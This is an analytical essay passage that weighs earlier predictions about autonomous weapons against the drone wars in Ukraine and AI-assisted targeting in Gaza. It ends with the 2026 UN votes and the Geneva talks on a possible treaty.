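Other writers overstated the prediction, because jamming gave armies a strong reason to want autonomy but did not force them to adopt it. Atherton (2018), in *To understand autonomous weapons, think about electronic warfare*, called remote piloting "an anomaly of open skies" because American drones had flown where nobody was shooting them down or jamming them. Atherton concluded that in future wars such machines "will need to operate on their own". But both armies in Ukraine found that a fibre-optic cable could defeat jamming while a person kept control all the way to the target. The Institute for the Study of War thought Russian developers probably chose cable partly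 to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature.

How much autonomy drones need also depends on where the jammers are. The head of a Ukrainian drone company said in 2024 that Russia was placing jammers along the front line, not beside the targets, so crews struggled to stay connected from the moment of launch. Software that takes over for the last 500 metres can't help a drone that never gets that close to its target. If jamming covers the whole flight, an army without fibre-optic cable has a reason to let software search for targets as well.

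This gives some support to Sparrow's further prediction that armies would eventually stop requiring human approval. In 2025 Russia was reportedly launching dozens of drones a day that selected their own targets, and in 2026 Ukraine was testing similar systems. But people still choose the target in most drone attacks on both sides, and *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) described the end of human targeting as a worry about the future.

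Arkin quotes a writer named Adams, who forecast in the winter of 2001–02 that weapons would become "too fast, too small, too numerous" and create a battlefield too complex for humans to direct. Ukraine's drones are small and numerous, but people still direct most of them.

### Cheap, but not yet everywhere

The Future of Life Institute letter predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they need no rare materials. It was right that they would be cheap, since the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia carried an ordinary consumer computer.

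The letter also said that such weapons were feasible "within years, not decades". The alleged Terminator test came about nine years later, with the type of machine the letter gave as an example, a quadcopter that searches for people and kills them. If the test happened, the forecast was good, though "years, not decades" would have covered almost any date before 2035.

Autonomous weapons have not yet spread as the letter predicted. Drones that choose their own targets are still rare even in Ukraine, and neither war has produced a confirmed case of terrorists or warlords using them. Part of what the letter warned about did happen, but with drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions, which its definition of autonomous weapons excluded. Russian pilots used these drones to hunt civilians around Kherson, and the drones were cheap enough to be a terror weapon without choosing their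 own targets.

### Telling civilians from fighters

Sharkey argued in 2012 that robots lacked adequate sensors, common sense and a usable definition of a civilian. The definition was a problem because a computer can follow only what a programmer can write down, and the law defines a civilian mainly as someone who is not a combatant. He expected at most "limited" discrimination, in narrow circumstances, "within the next fifty years". Software was recognising military vehicles in combat within about 13 years. This does not refute him, because he gave fifty years as an outer limit and was mostly writing about people.

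In a 2016 article, Sparrow made the more precise prediction that autonomous weapons might reliably recognise tanks, artillery, ships and aircraft within a set area, but not insurgents or infantry in a city. He even thought that existing systems could already tell military from civilian machines in those easier settings. He was right about which cases were easier, but they have proved harder than he thought. Interceptors do well against Shaheds, which few civilian objects resemble. Against ground targets, however, a Lancet swerved from an armoured vehicle into a pile of debris, and automatic recognition was still making many errors in late 2026.

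Recognising an object correctly may not be enough either. The May 2013 article *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, which checks a radar signal against a database but cannot determine whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school. Software that looks for propane tanks has the same weakness, because it could identify a tank perfectly without being able to determine whether the tank supplied an army or a neighbourhood.

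Nobody has published a fair test of whether a weapon can tell a fighter from a civilian in a crowd, so Human Rights Watch's claim that fully autonomous robots "would be incapable" of meeting the law's standards remains unproven. The claim was also too sweeping, because a commander can obey the law with a weapon that recognises very little if he sends it only where there are no civilians. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the claim misunderstands the law and ignores how armies deploy such weapons.

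The war in Gaza raised a version of the problem that Sharkey had not described. Lavender reportedly learned from examples of militants, so it needed no definition of a civilian. But people still had to choose the examples, which reportedly included civil defence workers.

### Do machines fight more lawfully than soldiers?

Arkin was "convinced" that machines could behave more ethically than soldiers, but he also called it "too early to tell" whether his own project would succeed. In IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, he said that a robot could "eventually" obey the law better than people do, and that using it might then be a "moral imperative". Because he gave no date, the wars can't refute his claim, but they can show whether his reasons fit the weapons that armies have built.

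Few of those weapons are relevant, because Arkin defined an autonomous weapon much as Heyns did. Arkin's definition excludes drones with terminal guidance, because the pilot designates the target, and Lavender, because it did not carry out attacks. It includes drones that hunt for targets within an area and, arguably, the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia.

Arkin argued that robots could behave more ethically than soldiers, partly because a robot need not protect itself and so can hold fire when it is unsure. Small drones are expendable, but their makers advertise how often they hit rather than how often they hold fire. He also expected robots to have better sensors than a soldier's eyes, including radar that sees through walls. In 2025 the cameras on FPV drones were reportedly inadequate even at 500 metres. Arkin hoped that robots would record and report violations by their own side, but the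 ten drones in the Terminator test reportedly had no cameras.

Arkin's best-known reason for expecting autonomous weapons to behave more ethically than soldiers, that machines feel neither fear nor anger, is true of the software in both wars. But Arkin also lists revenge, the lack of a clearly defined enemy, and pressure to produce a high body count as causes of war crimes. Abraham's sources described revenge and pressure for targets among the people using the software.

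Arkin's comparison also depends on how badly soldiers behave. He cites a survey that the US Army published in 2006 of soldiers and marines in Iraq:

- About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging property without need.
- Seventeen per cent agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents.
- Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.

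These figures are alarming, but they describe troops who met civilians face to face. A drone that chooses its own targets mostly replaces a drone pilot or an artillery crew, so an army would need to know how often those pilots and crews kill civilians.

The pilots who hunted civilians around Kherson are better evidence for Arkin's low opinion of soldiers. Software that obeyed the laws of war would have behaved better, but commanders who wanted those civilians dead would not have installed it.

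#### What a fair comparison would need

No comparison of civilian harm from AI-guided and human-guided strikes appears to be public, though an army may have an unreleased one. The published figures for Ukraine mostly compare hit rates. Shabibi compares two periods in Somalia with different rules for strikes.

A fair comparison would use the same type of drone and explosive against the same kinds of target. It would also have to account for crews choosing when to switch guidance on. If they use it mostly where jamming is heaviest, and jamming is heaviest at the front, where few civilians remain, guided drones will look safer than they are. An army could avoid this by choosing the method at random whenever either would do, as doctors do in trials of two treatments.

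To test Arkin's argument, which is about sparing people, researchers would have to count attacks that did not happen. An ordinary strike log would not record a pilot who sees a child and turns away, or software that holds fire.

The choice of measure could also decide the result. Suppose 15 of every 100 piloted drones and 75 of every 100 guided ones hit their targets, roughly as CSIS reports. Suppose also, using invented rates, that one hit in 50 harms a civilian and one lost drone in 100 does so when it crashes.

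| | Piloted all the way | Guided by software |
|---|---|---|
| Hits per 100 launches | 15 | 75 |
| Civilians harmed per 100 launches | 1.15 | 1.75 |
| Civilians harmed per 100 targets hit | 7.7 | 2.3 |

The guided drones harm more civilians per launch but far fewer per target hit. An army that wants to destroy a fixed number of trucks should prefer them, but one that launches as many drones as it can build will harm more civilians by using them.

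Testing whether self-targeting drones harm fewer civilians than piloted ones would require a large but attainable number of attacks. If one piloted attack in 100 harms a civilian and the software halves that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 attacks of each type for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Observers reported that Russia launched 30 to 50 self-targeting drones a day in 2025, a rate that would reach 4,700 in three to five months. Finding out who died would be harder, especially behind enemy lines.

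Even a clear result in Arkin's favour would not persuade everyone. Sparrow replied in 2016 that an army cannot justify killing two civilians for every ten fighters by pointing out that others kill three. In his view, people may demand that attackers never deliberately or negligently kill civilians, even though soldiers often fail to meet that standard. He also rejected the argument that robots are justified because civilians might prefer them. If an invader lets civilians choose between dangerous soldiers and less dangerous machines, they may sensibly choose the machines, but they have not consented to either. This reply works against an invader who claims permission, but it is weaker against someone who simply wants fewer civilians to die in a war already under way.

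### Approval, blame and the decision to go to war

Asaro warned about people who approve targets like automatons, and Abraham's sources described something close to that in Gaza, though the army denies much of their account. The warning was less accurate about the cause. Asaro imagined a poorly trained person at a screen, and many others expected attention to fade as people got used to trusting a machine. In Abraham's account, trained intelligence officers stopped checking because the army allowed it. If that is right, supervision fell because commanders reduced it, and they could have restored it with another order.

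The two wars gave the least support to the prediction that nobody would be responsible for deaths caused by autonomous weapons. Scientific American reasoned that people would not know which targets a weapon might select, so nobody could be blamed for the deaths. But in the Zaporizhzhia strike, the best-documented case, people chose the site and trained the software. They may never face a court because Russia is unlikely to hand them over, not because the drone acted alone.

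Sparrow's own version is untested because it covers only machines that choose so freely that their commanders no longer control them, and no such machine is known to have appeared in either war.

The two wars barely tested the prediction that robots would make wars easier to start. Russia invaded in 2022 with large numbers of soldiers, and the war in Gaza began when Hamas-led militants crossed the border. Neither attacker expected to fight without losses. The American and Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026 fits the prediction better, because most of the known attacks were strikes from a distance. But governments fought such campaigns long before AI, and Sparrow said that the worry applies to remotely piloted weapons too. Historians might one day settle the question if they find cabinet papers showing that leaders chose war because they expected to lose machines rather than soldiers.

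### What most writers missed

Early writers expected autonomy to arrive in new and expensive machines. In 2007 Sparrow described an experimental unmanned fighter aircraft and an American munition designed to search 33 square miles and choose among three warhead settings. In Ukraine, autonomy came as software for small drones that armies were already losing by the thousand, and an update can make a crew's weapon more autonomous.

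Sharkey's word "piecemeal" describes this well. He was wrong to expect little warning, since campaigners had warned about such weapons for a decade and Ukrainian officials announced many of their systems.

The bigger surprise was that the first large moral controversy concerned lists and databases. Most definitions of an autonomous weapon, and much of the debate, left out software that only suggests targets. Yet armies were already targeting people by patterns in their behaviour. In the opening paragraph of his 2012 article, Sharkey mentioned American "signature strikes", attacks on people whose conduct looks suspicious but whose identity may be unknown. He used them to show how quickly drones were spreading, not to warn about how armies pick their targets.

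Renic and Schwarz name three more Israeli systems that collect and analyse intelligence: Alchemist, Fire Factory and Depth of Wisdom. Ukraine has large targeting databases too. According to the Institute for the Study of War, its Delta system combines information from drones, satellites, cameras and troops. A connected program analyses battlefield video, uses an AI called Avengers to find targets, and passes them to units that can strike. Ukraine's software has caused much less controversy than Lavender, probably because it looks for tanks and soldiers on a battlefield and does not have to guess who belongs to an armed group.

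Some writers did examine the targeting process early. Sparrow and Asaro raised it in passing, and Schwarz argued before either war that the hard moral questions lay in the back-end work of selecting targets. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* pointed out that a weapon's judgement is only as good as its database, and explained why people trust such databases too much. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had complained that programmers give functions names such as "UNDERSTAND", which describe what they hope the program does. He suggested calling the function "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood.

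McDermott's trick of replacing a suggestive label with a meaningless one also works on target lists. An officer who reads that a man scores 90 as a suspected militant is reading an interpretation of the data. If the screen said that he scored 90 on G0034, the officer would have to ask what G0034 measures, and would learn that the man's phone habits resemble those of people on another list.

The same article criticised Arkin's plan to give robots a sense of guilt. This "guilt" was a number that would rise each time a person reported a violation, and the robot would stop firing when the number reached a limit. The Israeli army reportedly also used a score with a limit, but to put people on a list. Officers could reportedly change the limit when they ran short of names, so the effect of such a score depends on who controls the limit.

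### Which objections are stronger now

The objection that human approval can be merely nominal has gained the most support. Before 2023 it relied mainly on psychology and hypothetical examples, but now there is testimony from officers who gave such approval. Sparrow's argument that rivalry and jamming would weaken human control has also gained support, though more for steering than for choosing whom to kill. The blanket claims that machines can never tell military from civilian objects, and that nobody could be held responsible for what they do, have lost support. The hope that removing angry soldiers from the process would remove revenge as a motive for killing has also lost support.

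Better evidence about strikes cannot settle the dignity objection, which does not depend on error rates. It also cannot settle whether civilians are owed perfect care or, as Arkin holds, only better care than soldiers give. People who accept Arkin's standard can use casualty figures to judge whether a weapon meets it, but they cannot use them to prove that the standard is right.

Events can still bear on the dignity objection to some extent, however. Sparrow's version is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. He conceded in 2016 that if the robot is only a means by which a commander kills, the objection depends on what people think respect for an enemy requires, which is partly a matter of convention. Europeans once thought it dishonourable to kill with a crossbow, but few people now think it worse than killing with a rifle. This version of the objection will weaken if soldiers on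 both sides come to regard death by a self-targeting drone as no different from death by a shell, and strengthen if they come to regard it as especially degrading. Interviews with soldiers and with the families of the dead might show which is happening, but hit rates and error rates would not.

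## What became of the case for banning such weapons in advance?

If the reports about Russian and Ukrainian drones are right, it is too late to ban autonomous weapons before anyone uses them. Governments could still forbid the most troubling kind, weapons that search for people to attack, before armies come to rely on them. In Geneva in November 2026, governments agreed to spend two more years working on an international instrument but did not promise that it would be binding. The talks cover weapons, so they leave out the software that caused most of the controversy in Gaza.

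### Why campaigners wanted to act early

Human Rights Watch and Heyns asked states to act before armies had the weapons. Renouncing a weapon is harder once an army has bought it and trained with it, because the army must find a replacement and its suppliers will lobby against the change. A government that came to regret its autonomous weapons could also scrap them but not recall copies of the software that rivals or armed groups had made.

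Campaigners' favourite precedent was the ban on blinding lasers. In 1995, before any army had fielded lasers designed to blind people permanently, states outlawed them in a protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Autonomous weapons fit this precedent poorly. Armies gave up little under the protocol, because they kept the lasers they valued for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and only had to take care not to blind people with them. A blinding laser is also a separate device, while an area-hunting drone may differ from a drone with terminal guidance only in its software.

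Opponents replied that nobody can regulate a weapon well before it exists. In 2013 lawmakers did not know how often such a weapon would hit the wrong person or which functions armies would want. They might have banned a weapon that would have spared civilians, and Riesen still thought a ban premature in early 2022. They might also have written a definition that missed the real problem. This worry proved sound, since the definition Heyns used does not cover Lavender.

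### What the wars did to the argument

Armies now depend on autonomy, mostly in the form of terminal guidance. If the hit rates CSIS reported are about right, a Ukrainian unit that gave up terminal guidance would need roughly five times as many drones to hit the same number of targets. No government in that position would sign a treaty forbidding it, though the usual definition of an autonomous weapon excludes it anyway.

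Armies depend much less on drones that search an area and choose their own targets. Activists quoted in the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said such drones had appeared in a few conflicts but had not been widely deployed. The argument for early restraint therefore still applies to them. Governments may have little time to act on it, because a company that can build a drone with terminal guidance has already done much of the work needed to build one that chooses its own targets.

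Campaigners can now also point to victims. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia are an awkward example, since the main wrong was attacking a petrol station in a city with explosives. The worry that the damage would be hard to undo has better support. The drone carried a consumer computer, Ukrainian experts could read its code, and each army studies the other's wreckage. Before the Geneva conference, the UN human rights office warned that weapons that target people might become increasingly easy for armed groups and criminals to get unless states prohibited them, according to the Turkish broadcaster A News.

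Use in war also changes what people accept as human control. If armies spend ten years treating a soldier's decision to launch a drone as control over whatever it attacks, a treaty that requires human control may end up requiring only that decision. But wartime practice can also favour restraint. Ukraine says that a person decides on every strike, and if an army fighting for its country's survival can follow that rule, other governments will find it hard to call the rule impractical.

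Opponents of a ban once had to cite benefits that nobody had measured, but they can now cite jamming, which can cut the link between a drone and its operator. A ban can still come after a weapon is in use, as in 1997, when many states prohibited anti-personnel mines that armies had used for decades. But fear of invasion can weaken an existing ban. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the mine treaty.

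The old objection to a ban, that the weapons were too hypothetical to regulate, has also lost force. Some governments now argue that existing law is enough, but they could have made that argument just as easily in 2013. Lawmakers still lack the error rates they need to decide how strict to be, but armies and manufacturers are best placed to measure those rates, and a treaty could require them to do so.

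### Which rules still make sense

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still uses the language of prevention, though its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls autonomous weapons "already a reality". The ICRC wants states to ban those whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

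A ban on targeting people would cover the drones in the alleged test near Bakhmut. It would probably not cover the drone in Zaporizhzhia, which was apparently looking for propane tanks, so that case depends on the restrictions. A rule allowing such weapons to fly only where there are no civilians would have forbidden the attack. The existing law of war very likely forbade it too, but a prosecutor might have to prove what the Russians believed about the petrol station, whereas the new rule would require proof only of where they sent the drone.

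A weapon that targets tanks also kills their crews, so the best reason for treating people and objects differently as targets is still that software recognises vehicles more easily than it recognises fighters or surrender. Neither that reason nor the demand for predictability ever depended on the weapons being new.

Advocates of a ban can no longer hope to avoid the whole technology. A government that wanted no software in the final stage of any attack would now have to take working weapons away from soldiers who use them every day.

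### Scholars changed their examples more than their opinions

*The Use of AI and Robotics in Armed Conflicts*, by Meslin, ten Thij and colleagues, compares academic papers from 2012 to 2022 with papers from 2022 to February 2024. They searched three databases for peer-reviewed work in English that combined terms for AI or robots with terms for war. Of the 162 articles they found, they obtained and analysed 70 from the earlier period and 44 from the later one.

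Later papers discussed hypothetical cases less and weapons already in use more, especially in the technical debate. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, a common view was that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist, and one paper still said so in 2021. Later papers counted some loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, as autonomous weapons in use. This change is partly a matter of definition, because the Harpy, a loitering munition, had worked that way for years.

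Opinions moved much less, and the researchers found no significant shift in overall attitudes to the weapons. They also recorded each paper's view of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that has campaigned for a ban since 2013. The share of papers in favour rose from 22.9 per cent (16 papers) to 25 per cent (11 papers), and the share against fell from 4.3 per cent (three papers) to 2.3 per cent (one paper).

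With samples this small, a standard calculation suggests that the comparison would reliably detect a rise in support only if support reached nearly half of the later papers. Only eight of the 44 later papers mentioned the war in Ukraine, and seven mentioned the war in Gaza. The search also ended two months before Abraham's report on Lavender, so it cannot show how the argument about target lists changed the field.

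Public opinion matters to the legal argument because the law of war refers to "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties don't cover. Meslin and colleagues describe a survey of 1,006 Americans by Ondřej Rosendorf and two co-authors, published in 2022, in which respondents judged strikes that harmed civilians. The more autonomous the weapon, the less they approved of the strike and the less ethical they thought it. As autonomy rose, they blamed the machine, its manufacturer and the software developer more, but they blamed the operator and the commander just as much. They blamed people more than machines at every level of autonomy.

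Campaigners can cite the first result, but the second is awkward for anyone who expects the public to excuse commanders. The survey covered one country and asked only about strikes that went wrong. People might be more tolerant of a drone that intercepts Shaheds over their own city.

### The votes in New York

Diplomacy had stalled before either war. In December 2021, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion, a review conference of the weapons convention promised only to "intensify" its work. The ICRC saw the outcome as a missed opportunity.

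Supporters of new rules then turned to the UN General Assembly, where no single state can block a decision. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on a draft in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes in December. The Assembly's figures below come from Human Rights Watch for 2023 and from UN records for 2024 and 2025. The committee's figures come from the United Nations for 2023 and, for October 2026, from an AFP dispatch in The Straits Times, *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The rest of the committee's figures come from two Stop Killer Robots reports, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

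| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Informal talks in New York, open to all states |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Finish the elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | No vote by 21 November | Negotiations on rules |

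Support in the committee hardly changed as the resolutions went from requesting a report to requesting negotiations. In 2024 the sponsors left out any mandate to negotiate because a small number of states, notably the United States, strongly opposed it, according to Human Rights Watch. In October 2026 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea cast the five votes against. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the states that abstained.

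These totals overstate the support for a treaty. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and a government can vote for negotiations while hoping that they produce only guidelines. At the Geneva conference a month later, Stop Killer Robots counted a little over 95 states in favour of a treaty, well below the 163 that had voted for the resolution.

### The Geneva conference

The weapons convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Its group of governmental experts made some progress, adopting a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The ICRC had welcomed the elements in the draft as a fair account of where states were converging. But the experts did not settle whether an eventual instrument should be binding.

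The review conference opened on 16 November with three competing proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to start negotiating rules. The ICRC and campaign groups wanted binding rules within a year. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. Russia then objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate, which blocked the agenda for the whole first day.

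The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. The experts will "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and recommend in 2028 what legal form it should take. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. Procedural disputes also prevented the conference from formally reviewing the convention, which was its purpose.

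RBC-Ukraine, citing the Guardian, reported that diplomats accused the Russian delegation of deliberately dragging out the talks. It also listed Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. Many of the countries that build military AI therefore resisted binding rules, much as Heyns had predicted vested interests would.

The new mandate goes further than the old one by requiring the experts to produce an instrument. But Russia and the United States will still be able to veto the instrument in 2028. The same convention banned blinding lasers even though states had the same veto, probably because no major power thought it needed them.

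Supporters of a treaty could go elsewhere, and Stop Killer Robots had named the General Assembly as a possible forum before the conference began. The mine ban is the most encouraging precedent. When members of the weapons convention could not agree to prohibit anti-personnel mines, a group of governments concluded their own treaty outside it in little more than a year. The United States, Russia, China and India have never joined that treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would probably bind neither Russia nor Israel. Its supporters would have to hope that it made the weapons disreputable enough to influence armies outside it. It could still restrain companies in member states that supply parts and software.

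### The software the talks leave out

The talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, so a treaty using that definition would not cover Lavender, even if everything Abraham's sources said is true. Stop Killer Robots (2026) nevertheless cites the Lavender report in its August paper urging states to negotiate.

The definition also gives armies a bad incentive. If a treaty forbade drones that automatically attack people whom software has rated as fighters, an army could seat an officer at a screen to approve a name every 20 seconds and then claim that its system only gives advice.

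States could extend a ban on autonomous weapons to any system whose targets people approve without real review. This would closely follow the moral argument for a ban, but it would be hard to enforce. The same software could become unlawful in a busy week, when people had less time to review targets, and an inspector could not detect this by examining the software.

A simpler proposal keeps the definition of the weapon and adds a duty for people to check any target that AI suggests. The Geneva draft may have contained something close to this. RBC-Ukraine reported that American and Russian delegates had removed a requirement that a person verify AI-determined targets before a strike. The report is second-hand, and it is unclear whether the requirement would have covered target lists or only weapons. A bare duty to check would also make it easy for reviewers to approve targets as a formality.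 To be useful, the rule would have to specify what evidence the reviewer must see and require the army to log what the reviewer saw.

Governments could also deal with advisory tools separately. The First Committee already has a broader resolution on AI in the military domain. In 2025 it also approved a text on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, the United Nations reported, so diplomats sometimes treat software as a danger even when it is not itself a weapon. A political declaration on responsible military AI, which the United States launched in 2023, also covers decision-support tools. None of these texts is binding, so governments can agree to them more easily but can also ignore them more easily.

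The strongest objection to putting advisory tools in the weapons treaty is that doing so could prevent the narrower agreement. States that will not accept binding rules for a few kinds of drone are unlikely to accept them for software used throughout their intelligence services. Compliance would also be harder to verify. Investigators can recover a crashed drone, as they did in Ukraine, but an army keeps its target database on its own computers, among its most sensitive secrets.

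Scope is another problem, because a rule on "military AI" would also cover translation programs and searchable manuals. States could limit the rule to software that proposes particular people for attack, such as Lavender.

Schmitt's view that existing law already governs those who approve attacks is a weaker objection, because existing law also governs those who launch autonomous weapons. If that made new rules for target lists unnecessary, it would make new rules for autonomous drones unnecessary too. Governments that accept the need for rules on drones have to explain why a person wrongly rated as a fighter needs less protection when an officer has pressed a button to approve the attack.

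Governments could still ban, in advance, sending a list of suspected fighters straight to drones that find and kill them without anyone's approval. Such lists and such drones already exist, but no public report shows an army combining them in this way. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people would cover the combination, and banning it would not require any army to give up anything it is known to depend on.
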